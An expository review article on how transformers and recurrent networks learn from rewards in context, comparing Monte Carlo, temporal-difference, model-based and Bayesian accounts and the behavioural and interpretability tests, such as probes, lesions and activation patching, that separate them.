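# Internal mechanisms of in-context reinforcement learning in transformers

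## Learning from context without changing weights

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a neural network uses rewards recorded in its input to improve its behaviour, while its weights stay fixed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Some networks, many of them transformers (the architecture behind current language models), improve at a new task without this adjustment. Their input, called the context, is a growing record of states, actions and rewards, and their later actions receive more reward than their earlier ones.

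Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. One of their tests is Dark Room, a game played on a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. Every episode starts in the centre and lasts 20 steps. At each step the transformer receives its own coordinates and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The coordinates don't show where the goal is, so at first the network can only search. Its context carries over from one episode to the next, and over many episodes its score rises to near the maximum without any change to its weights. In one of the paper's grid games, improvement first appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four.

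The rising score does not show what the network computes, because several methods would soon produce much the same path in a game this simple. The network could store the cell where a reward last appeared and walk there. It could estimate how much reward is likely to follow from each cell and move towards cells with higher estimates. It could also keep a probability of reward for each of the 81 cells and rule out those that gave none.

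Plain memorisation is easier to rule out. Laskin and colleagues also used bandits, tasks with a single state and a choice among actions ("arms") whose average payoffs are unknown. In training, the rewards lay mostly under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time; in testing, even-numbered arms had that advantage. A fixed habit of pulling odd arms would have failed, but the network did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler hypothesis, that earlier networks find the pretraining task most like the present one and act as if they were in that task. The reversal does not fully exclude this, because rewards under even arms did sometimes occur in the bandit training.

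### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At time $t$ the agent (whatever chooses the actions) is in a state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and moves to a state $S_{t+1}$. The odds of each next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow,

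$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The Q-value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

Policy evaluation means estimating $v_\pi$ for a fixed policy. Policy improvement uses such estimates to change the policy, for example by shifting probability towards actions with high Q-values. Alternating between the two can lead to an optimal policy.

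There are two classic ways to evaluate a policy from experience. A Monte Carlo estimate waits for the whole return and averages the returns that followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects its estimate $\hat v$ after every step, using the TD error

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t).$$

Suppose the current state has an estimated value of 2, the next state has an estimated value of 3, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The TD error is then $1 + 0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 1.7$. A positive error means the outcome was better than expected, so the estimate for the current state should rise. TD learning uses its own estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping, whereas Monte Carlo methods use only the rewards actually received.

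Most of the theory assumes a linear estimate, $\hat v(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $w$ a vector of coefficients. The TD update is then

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\phi(S_t)$$

with a step size $\alpha$. It is easy to confuse $w$ with the weights of the neural network. In in-context learning the network's weights do not move. If a transformer does run this update, then $w$, or something equivalent to it, has to exist in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input.

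A model-based method takes a different route. It estimates the transitions and rewards themselves, say by counting how often each action led to each state, and then computes values or plans from those estimates. A Bayesian method goes further and keeps a posterior, the probability of each possible task $\theta$ given the record $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta).$$

In Dark Room, the possible tasks are the 81 goal positions. Each unrewarded visit to a new cell reduces that cell's probability to zero and raises the probability of the cells not yet ruled out. The first reward puts all the probability on the rewarded cell. Thompson sampling draws one task at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best in that task.

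### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In text a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning it may be a single state, action or reward, or one vector that stacks a whole transition. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. At position $i$, layer $\ell$ adds the output of an attention step, $a_i^\ell$, and of a small feed-forward network, $f_i^\ell$:

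$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

The running vector $h_i$ is called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the internals of these networks, describes layers as "reading" from the stream by a linear projection and "writing" to it by addition. Because the final vector is therefore a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of separate components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this decomposition as central to the study of mechanisms.

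Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each position produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ (no relation to the value of a state). In the standard softmax form, an attention head outputs

$$\sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt d)}\; v_j ,$$

a weighted average of the value vectors at position $i$ and before it, where $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights are positive and sum to one. A layer runs several heads side by side.

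Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation, and leaves $\sum_j (q_i^\top k_j)\,v_j$. Theorists often write it in matrix form. Put the $n$ transitions of the context in the first $n$ columns of a matrix $Z$ and the state in question in the last column. One layer then computes

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \tfrac{1}{n}\,P_\ell Z_\ell M \,(Z_\ell^\top Q_\ell Z_\ell).$$

Here $Q_\ell$ combines the query and key matrices, $P_\ell$ acts as the value matrix, and the fixed mask $M$ excludes the last column from the sum over data. Linear attention is useful here because each layer sums vectors multiplied by scalars over the context, and a TD update over a batch of transitions has the same form. However, linear attention scores can be negative and need not sum to one, so a proof about linear attention does not carry over to softmax attention without further work.

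### What the pretraining asks for

Pretraining sets the weights, and what it rewards or imitates affects how much we can learn from later finding an algorithm in the model. Four kinds of pretraining are in use.

In algorithm distillation, Laskin and colleagues ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its full learning history on each, from the poor early episodes to the good late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action $a_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$ and the current observation $o_t$, by minimising $-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$. For the grid games they collected 2,000 such histories. A control network trained only on expert play, which shows no learning, failed to learn in context in most settings, so the progress in the histories matters. A transformer trained on every tenth episode of a history learned from less experience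 than the original algorithm needed.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced decision-pretrained transformers, which learn to predict the optimal action from the current state and a record of interactions, possibly random ones. The training label is the action that someone who knew the task would take. In a ten-by-ten Dark Room with goals held out of training, the network reached an average return of 61.5 when given random records whose average return was 1.1. On bandits, it explored about as well as standard exploration algorithms, although none of its training labels were chosen to encourage exploration.

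In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) put both methods in one framework that helps explain why this happens. They proved that, given enough data and a sufficiently expressive network, the transformer imitates the expert's average behaviour conditional on the record so far. In algorithm distillation, the expert has no more information than the transformer. In decision pretraining, the expert has access to the task's identity but the transformer does not, so the transformer's best prediction spreads probability over every action that might still be optimal. Sampling from that prediction produces exploration, and Lee and colleagues proved that under idealised assumptions it amounts to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling.

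A third approach trains the network on reward or value without specifying how it should learn. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained a large transformer on reward across a vast pool of simulated 3D tasks, with some early imitation of a smaller network also trained on reward. In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to discover which objects to combine. It spent its first trials trying combinations, some of which didn't work, and fetched the right objects faster in later trials. Across the test tasks, more trials improved the score in over 80% of cases. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simpler problem of policy evaluation. They trained linear-attention transformers to output good value estimates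 on randomly generated tasks. With the weights fixed, a 15-layer network's average error over 300 tasks fell as the context grew.

Finally, large language models are trained primarily to predict the next token of text, although commercial models also go through later rounds of training, so their results don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, puzzles in which four numbers must combine to make 24. After each attempt, they added the attempt and its scores to the prompt. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, prompted as a judge. Within 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once. Independent attempts, with a checker to pick out any correct answer, solved 49%. Part of the exploration came from outside the model, because the researchers alternated between asking it for something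 new and asking for the best answer so far. When the model could choose between the two, it solved 84%.

These cases differ in how much of the algorithm the training targets already contained. At one extreme, Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained a transformer to output the precomputed result of an update of SARSA, a TD method for Q-values. Finding SARSA inside such a network confirms that training worked, but the network had little else to learn. Algorithm distillation is close to this, because its targets are the actions of a learning algorithm at every stage of its progress. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising when a network trained to imitate algorithms turns out to implement one. Finding an algorithm is more informative in a network trained only to produce accurate values or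 earn reward, because many different internal computations would have satisfied the training. For networks trained on text, nobody can say with confidence how much of any given algorithm the targets contained, because text includes textbooks, program code and countless accounts of people learning by trial and error.

### Four claims about an algorithm

A statement such as "transformers do temporal-difference learning in context" can mean several things that need different evidence.

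The claim that a transformer implements a reinforcement learning algorithm in context may mean only that it *can* run the algorithm. The usual proof is to write down weight matrices and check that the forward pass, one run of the input through the layers, carries out the algorithm's steps. Lin and colleagues did this approximately for Thompson sampling and for two methods based on confidence bounds, which favour actions whose payoff is still uncertain. Such a construction shows that the architecture is powerful enough, but not whether any training process would find those weights, a limit that Liang and Lai acknowledge in their own existence theorem. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Lin and colleagues on this point. They consider the constructed weights overly complicated and see no evidence that they can be learned.

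Showing that training actually produces such weights requires inspecting a trained network or proving a result about the training process. Wang, Blaser and colleagues inspected small linear-attention networks and found weights that implement TD learning. Liang and Lai proved that training converges to the SARSA weights, but only when it starts near them. This work is feasible because the networks are small enough that researchers can tell what each block of a matrix does.

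With a large language model, researchers mostly study activations instead. They then claim that the activations contain the algorithm's quantities, such as TD errors, and that the model uses them. Finding a quantity in the activations does not show that the model uses it. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Song and colleagues measured how much attention each head paid to earlier responses with high and low rewards. Of 2,048 heads, 597 (29.1%) showed a statistically significant correlation with reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But high-reward responses also differ from low-reward ones in their wording, and a head might track that difference instead. Testing for use requires a lesion, which means setting a feature, or the attention to a token, to zero and measuring whether the improvement disappears.

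The weakest claim is that the network behaves like the algorithm. Song and colleagues found that performance rises with more context and falls when they shorten the context or remove the rewards, and they call this behavioural evidence a "duck test". Almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm would pass it. Even a close match in performance can mislead. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained decision-pretrained transformers and variants of them on bandits, and found that their performance could closely track that of Thompson sampling. On these bandits, Thompson sampling's choice probabilities depend on how often each arm was pulled and the rewards it gave, but not on the order of events. When Chen and colleagues changed the records in ways that don't affect the posterior, such as reordering events, the networks' action probabilities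 shifted systematically, which shows that the networks were computing something other than Thompson sampling.

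## Tests that separate the candidate algorithms

Chen and colleagues found the mismatch with Thompson sampling by choosing records on which Thompson sampling makes a definite prediction. The same strategy works for the other candidates. Monte Carlo, temporal-difference, model-based and Bayesian learners all reach roughly the right values given enough data, but their estimates differ on short or lopsided records.

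### Eight episodes, several answers

A textbook example has two states, A and B, and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. Seven more episodes start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The task is to estimate the values of A and B from these eight episodes.

B gave a reward on six of eight visits, so Monte Carlo, TD and a fitted model all estimate its value as 0.75. For A, Monte Carlo averages the returns that followed it. The only one was 0, so $V(A) = 0$. In the fitted model, A always leads to B without a reward, so A is also worth 0.75. TD learning gives 0.75 too, provided it goes through the eight episodes repeatedly until its estimates stop changing, a procedure called batch TD. The Monte Carlo estimate fits the observed returns better, with no error on A. But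 if the process is Markov, what happens in B doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so 0.75 is the better prediction of future returns.

A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over B's probability of giving a reward produces yet another answer. After six rewards in eight visits, its mean estimate for B is $(6+1)/(8+2) = 0.7$, and if it assumes that A leads to B without reward, it values A at 0.7 too. This estimate quickly approaches 0.75 with more data, reaching 0.744 after 60 rewards in 80 visits. It also depends on the prior. Adding three imaginary rewards and one imaginary failure to the uniform prior would change the eight-visit estimate to about 0.71, and some priors give exactly 0.75. To test a Bayesian account this way, researchers need short records and good knowledge of the pretraining tasks.

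TD's answer depends on how many times it goes through the record. If both estimates start at zero and TD adds up the corrections from all eight episodes before applying them, A's TD error in the first sweep is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$, so $V(A)$ stays at 0, the same as the Monte Carlo answer. $V(A)$ starts to rise in the second sweep, because $V(B)$ is now positive. With a step size of 0.1, the first three sweeps take $V(B)$ to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744, and $V(A)$ to 0, 0.06 and 0.126. After 15 sweeps, $V(A)$ has reached only 0.57.

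The number of sweeps matters for transformers because one attention layer can perform roughly one sweep. A single-layer network that ran TD perfectly would look like a Monte Carlo learner here, and a 15-layer network with a fixed step size would give estimates between the two answers. Training could also give each layer its own step size. With a step of 1/8 in the first sweep and 1 in the second, both estimates reach exactly 0.75 after two sweeps. An intermediate answer is therefore poor evidence against TD unless the experimenter knows something about the network's depth and step sizes.

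### Why repeated TD matches a fitted model

Batch TD stops changing when the corrections for each state add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t:\,S_t = s}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(s)\big] = 0.$$

Dividing by the number of visits to $s$ and rearranging gives

$$\hat v(s) = \hat r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat v(s'),$$

where $\hat r(s)$ is the average reward that followed $s$ in the record, and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ is the fraction of visits to $s$ that led to $s'$. A model-based method that estimates rewards and transitions by counting then solves this same equation. TD never writes the frequencies down, but its final estimates depend on the record only through them. When each state has its own estimate, the two methods therefore end up with identical values for the process that produced the record.

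Batch TD and a model-based method can still differ when they evaluate a policy whose action frequencies don't match those in the record. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and by chance the record contains the rewarded action three times out of four. Batch TD weights the actions by their frequency in the record and gives 0.75. A model-based method that estimates each action's reward separately and then applies the policy's probabilities gives 0.5. In other cases, researchers have to examine TD before it has converged or look for its intermediate quantities inside the network.

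### Reward revaluation

Ordinary TD learning works online, making one correction after each step and then discarding the step, so changes in a state's value reach earlier states slowly. Suppose a learner values states A and B at 0.75, and the next eight episodes all start in B and give no reward. B has now given a reward on 6 of 16 visits. A learner that fits a model of the environment lowers both values to 0.375, because A still leads to B. Online TD lowers only B's value, leaving A's at 0.75 until the learner passes through A again.

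Psychologists call this manipulation reward revaluation. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) describe a maze version in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. A simulated agent explores freely and is then told that a reward has appeared at one location. On its first attempt, a model-based agent can take the shortest route from the start to the reward. An online TD agent must first experience paths that lead from the start to the reward. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it has taken those paths.

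TD can pass a revaluation test if it replays stored transitions between real steps, as the Dyna architecture does. Russek and colleagues note that with enough replay, its estimates become comparable to those of a model-based method. A transformer has past transitions in its context and can process all of them at every decision, so TD across its layers resembles replay more than online learning. Passing a revaluation test therefore counts against online TD and Monte Carlo, but it doesn't favour a fitted model over repeated TD.

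Another candidate, the successor representation, stores the discounted number of future visits to expect from each state to every other state, and computes values by multiplying these numbers by the current rewards. Its values change immediately when a reward changes, but not when a passage is blocked, because the stored visit counts still include the old route. A detour test, which puts a barrier on a learned path, can therefore detect a stored successor representation that a reward revaluation test would miss. A network that recomputed the visit counts from its context each time could pass both tests.

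### The two-step task

Researchers who study people and animals have long had to infer learning algorithms from choices alone. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that is now standard for this. On each trial a person picks one of two options, say left or right. Left leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On either screen the person chooses again between two options, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying money.

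Rare transitions that end in a reward help separate model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a participant picks left, reaches blue through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner, which reinforces actions without a model of where they lead, becomes more likely to pick left again. A model-based learner raises its value for blue and becomes more likely to pick right, which leads to blue more often. Across many trials, a model-free learner tends to repeat rewarded choices whatever the transition, while a model-based learner shows an interaction between reward and transition, tending to repeat rewarded choices after common transitions and switch after rare ones. The 17 participants, who each completed about 200 trials, showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median weight on the model-free one was 61%.

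TD run repeatedly over the whole record would also produce the interaction. Its value for left settles near 0.7 times red's value plus 0.3 times blue's, as a fitted model's does, so a win on blue raises the value of right more than the value of left. The interaction is therefore evidence that a learner uses the transition frequencies somehow, but it doesn't show that the learner plans.

Even that inference can fail, because simpler learners can look like planners, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) found in the simulations they report in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. Planning gave no advantage in the original task, where model-free and model-based agents tuned to maximize reward won on 55.8% and 55.7% of trials. They therefore studied a reduced version with 80% common transitions, no second choice, and reward chances of 80% and 20% that swapped between the screens every 50 trials.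 In this version planning helped, and the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials compared with 59.4% for the model-free agent. But the model-free agent, which ignored transitions, now showed the interaction too.

The false signature arises because the agent's preferences correlate with the events that follow. An option the agent strongly prefers is usually the better one, and choosing the better option produces more rewarded common transitions and more unrewarded rare ones. These two kinds of trial therefore cluster when the agent was likely to repeat its choice anyway. Adding a regression term for whether the agent had chosen the better option removed the false signature.

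The correction did not rule out two other strategies. The first, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", chooses left after a reward on red and right after a reward on blue, and reverses these choices if there was no reward. The agent acquires these habits by model-free learning and never predicts where an option will lead. A regression that includes earlier trials identifies this strategy, because only the latest trial affects its choice.

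The second strategy is harder to distinguish from planning. A "latent-state" agent keeps a probability that red is currently the better screen, updates it by Bayes' rule, and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its choices, like a planner's, depend on several past trials, with older trials counting less, and it earned about as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could separate the two by fitting both models to the choices and comparing how well each predicted them, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, far more than a typical experiment provides.

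Another limit of model comparison is that it picks a winner even when the true algorithm isn't among the candidates. In *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, Aubert, Köhler and colleagues (2025) proved that comparing fitted candidates by the probability they assign to later choices selects one that does nearly as well as the best candidate on the list, with an error that shrinks as the number of choices grows.

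A better remedy is to change the task. The experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reversed the transitions, so that the option that had usually led to one second-step state now usually led to the other. After a reversal, a fixed rule that bases the next choice on where the reward appeared stops working, while a planner that tracks the transitions can adapt.

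I expect this confound to be worse for transformers than for people. Akam and colleagues thought it unlikely to explain most human results, because participants did few trials and had learned the task's structure beforehand. They worried more about heavily trained animals, which have time to discover shortcuts. A transformer pretrained on thousands of two-step tasks with fixed transitions also has enough training to learn them.

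### Tests inside the network

Researchers can inspect a transformer's internals for evidence that its choices alone can't provide. The simplest method is decoding, in which they train a probe, usually a linear function of the activations, to predict some quantity, such as the value of the current state, and then test it on new tasks. If the probe succeeds, that quantity, or something correlated with it, can be recovered from the activations.

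Decoding a value estimate from a transformer's activations is weaker evidence that the transformer computes it than it seems. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. Probes can score well even on networks with random weights, and no activation can contain more information about a quantity than the input did. Any value estimate an in-context learner could compute is a function of its context, so a powerful enough probe could compute the value itself from a copy of the context in the activations. Linear probes reduce this risk, and comparisons with an untrained network and with the raw input help to measure it.

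A probe for one quantity may instead be detecting another that is correlated with it. The best safeguard is to test on records where the candidate quantities disagree, as Monte Carlo and TD do about A. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes that seemed to detect whether statements were true, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases below chance. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, could decode a state's value from a transformer trained on grid mazes, but straight-line distance to the goal gave a better fit than the value under the moves actually available. A failed probe, however, is poor evidence that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

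A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Google. They took a probe that decodes truth from the model's activations while the model, instructed to deceive, labels statements True or False. With a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features, they ranked features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

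In the lesion tests, removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid True or False answers, so the lesions had not simply broken it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* excludes probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability, and on this evidence I think that is right for claims about algorithms.

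Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which tokens affect a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the tokens for individual objects with over 90% accuracy, yet altering those tokens left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the count was much harder to decode from the same tokens, but altering them could change the answer.

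Attribution measures how much a decision depends on each part of the context. One method, integrated gradients, moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real record and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. In the A–B example, under Monte Carlo, $V(A)$ depends only on the one episode that visited A. Under repeated TD or a fitted model, it also depends on the episodes starting in B, so deleting one of the rewarded ones should lower $V(A)$ from 0.75 to 5/7, about 0.71. Fang and Rajan used attribution in their mazes to argue against route planning at the moment of decision.

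Attribution can show which parts of the context influenced an action, but not how the network used them. A transition next to the goal could matter because the network computes a TD error from it or because the network stores the reward's location. Blocking attention from the token that predicts the action to part of the context may not remove that part's influence, because other tokens may have copied the information in an earlier layer and can still pass it on.

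Lesions test whether the network needs a component. If a set of features carries TD errors, removing them should stop the value estimates from improving, while removing an equal number of random features should do little. The direction of the change can also indicate what the features do. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, the lesion changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 the other way, which suggests that those features had been pushing towards True. Suppressing positive TD errors should keep value estimates low, whereas general damage would more likely make them erratic. A lesion that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job.

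Activation patching can test a more specific claim. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. Suppose B gave a reward on six of eight visits in one record and on two of eight in another. If the network computes A's value from a stored value for B, then copying that stored value from the second run into the first should move $V(A)$ from 0.75 to 0.25. A shift to 0.25 is much stronger evidence than the mere fact that $V(A)$ changed. In Huang and Chang's counting network, swapped tokens often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it, so those tokens clearly influenced the count but didn't hold a clean copy of it.

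What a successful swap shows depends on how researchers translate between the algorithm and the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. Restricting the translation to linear functions prevents this, but is justified only if the network stores its quantities linearly.

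### A heuristic for one family of tasks

In Dark Room, the network may not have learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm, although I have assumed so far that there is one to find. Because the first reward reveals the goal's location, the network only needs to wander until it receives a reward and then keep returning to that cell. Because the training histories begin with poor play, it may also have learned to play badly when the history in its context looks like a beginner's. A network that followed these rules would improve over episodes without estimating values or weighing exploration against exploitation in any general way.

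The failure of Laskin and colleagues' control network is weak evidence against this, because the network was trained only on expert play. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records contain hardly any searching or failures, and the network had no chance to learn even the short rule. The bandit test with reversed odds rules out a fixed habit, but a rule such as "prefer arms that have given rewards" would pass it.

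The objection convinces me that Dark Room demands little. I am less convinced that the network contains nothing more general than the short rule, because even an exact Bayesian learner would behave much like the rule in this game. The disagreement is about whether the network's learning ability transfers to other tasks. If a network trained on Dark Room could learn from reward to collect keys and unlock boxes, the short rule would not explain it. Failure would be weaker evidence, since unfamiliar inputs can also break a network that does run a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

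Smaller changes to the game might be more informative. For example, two cells could give rewards, one on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. A network that returns to the latest rewarded cell will go back to the worse one whenever it has just given a reward, while a network that averages rewards will eventually choose the better one more often.

The table gives each account's predictions for the A–B example, revaluation (eight more episodes from B, all unrewarded) and the two-step task. The online TD row assumes that the A episode came first and that all estimates started at zero.

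| Account | $V(A)$ after eight episodes | $V(A)$ after revaluation | Does a reward after a rare transition favour switching? | What to look for inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0 | 0 | No | Average returns |
| Online TD | 0 | Unchanged until the next visit to A | No | Stored values and the latest TD error |
| One TD sweep over the context | 0 | 0 | No | One round of TD errors |
| Many TD sweeps over the context | Approaches 0.75 | Approaches 0.375 | Yes | Values revised from layer to layer |
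| Fitted model | 0.75 | 0.375 | Yes | Transition frequencies and average rewards |
| Bayesian, uniform prior on B | 0.70 | 0.39 | Yes, if it knows or learns the transitions | Probabilities of possible tasks, or counts that determine them |
| Heuristic based on the last reward | No value estimate | No value estimate | Yes, for reward-as-cue | Place of the latest reward |

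## Learning carried in the activity of recurrent networks

Recurrent networks learned from rewards with fixed weights several years before transformers did, and efforts to explain them ran into many of the same difficulties. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

$$h_t = f_W(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_W(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

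The input $x_t$ usually contains the current observation, the previous action and the reward that followed it. The weights $W$ are the same at every step, so anything the network learns about the current task must be stored in $h_t$.

A recurrent network can learn from reward by storing only one number in its activity. Suppose that one arm of a two-armed bandit pays on 75% of pulls and the other on 25%, and the network doesn't know which is which. Let the number $h$ start at zero, rise by 1 after a reward on the left arm or a failure on the right, and fall by 1 after the other two outcomes. Each rise multiplies the odds that the left arm is better by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each fall divides them by 3, so the odds are always $3^h$. After four rises and one fall, $h = 3$ and the probability that the left arm is better is 27/28, about 96%. The network picks left whenever $h$ is positive, and neither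 this rule nor the rule for updating $h$ changes as it learns.

### A slow loop and a fast loop

Two papers from November 2016 showed how training can find rules of this kind. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) called the approach deep meta-reinforcement learning, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave it the shorter name that later papers often use. The slow outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. It adjusts $W$ to increase the reward that the network collects over its whole stay of $T$ steps in a task, averaged over many tasks:

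$$J(W) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\Big].$$

In the fast inner loop, $W$ stays fixed and only the hidden state changes. RL² carries the hidden state across episodes within a task and resets it when a new task begins. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective favours exploration without an explicit bonus, because information gathered early leads to more reward later.

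Wang and colleagues tested this with an 11-armed bandit and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that gives 5. A random choice among the first ten earns 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the best arm on the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Thompson sampling, even when given the true prior, searched among the first ten arms, because the eleventh isn't the best arm in any possible task. The network's strategy here therefore wasn't Thompson sampling.

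When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, its performance on every bandit task fell to chance, so it was not following a fixed habit. The learned strategy also depended on the training tasks. Networks trained on bandits whose two payoff probabilities summed to 1 did better than networks trained on independent arms when tested on bandits of that kind, but worse when tested on independent arms. The one-number rule above is also weak on independent arms, because it counts a failure on the right as evidence for the left even when both arms might be bad.

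The quality of the inner algorithm depends on the outer loop. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network of Duan and colleagues earned 83.5 on average, slightly more than the 82.8 of an approximation to Gittins indices, a method that scores each arm separately and is Bayes-optimal for a discounted bandit without a time limit. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, while the Gittins method earned 463.7. When the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins choices, it performed as well as the Gittins method. The architecture could therefore run a better algorithm than reinforcement learning had found.

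Results were similar on random Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes per task, the network scored higher than every hand-designed method (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them), but with 100 episodes it scored below the best of them (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for such a network to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy: the model must be expressive enough, and the optimiser must be able to find the global optimum. The second condition seems not to have been met in the hardest bandit problem.

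### A model of the prefrontal cortex

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) proposed that the brain has the same two loops. In the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine carries TD errors, which produce learning directly by strengthening or weakening connections between neurons. In their proposal, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and activity in that region then does the fast learning. They simulated six sets of experiments on people and animals, mostly with a network of 48 LSTM units, whose gates control what the memory keeps and discards, and held the weights fixed during every test.

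In the first simulation, the network chose between two targets whose chances of reward depended on its recent choices. Like monkeys in the original experiments, it divided its choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each target. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value of a choice, all of which neuroscientists had found in monkeys' prefrontal neurons. The encoding of the last action and reward is weak evidence about the algorithm because the network receives both as inputs. The encoding of value is more informative because the network has to compute it from past outcomes, but many algorithms would compute a value.

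In the second simulation, the better arm of a bandit stayed the same for 100 trials in one period and swapped every 25 trials in another. A learner should give recent outcomes more weight when swaps are frequent. The network did so, as a simple value-learning model fitted to its choices had a higher learning rate in the volatile period. About 37% of the units tracked volatility. When the researchers reduced the activity of the two units that tracked it most strongly, the fitted learning rate fell. This showed that the network was using these units to set how fast it learned, which decoding alone could not have established.

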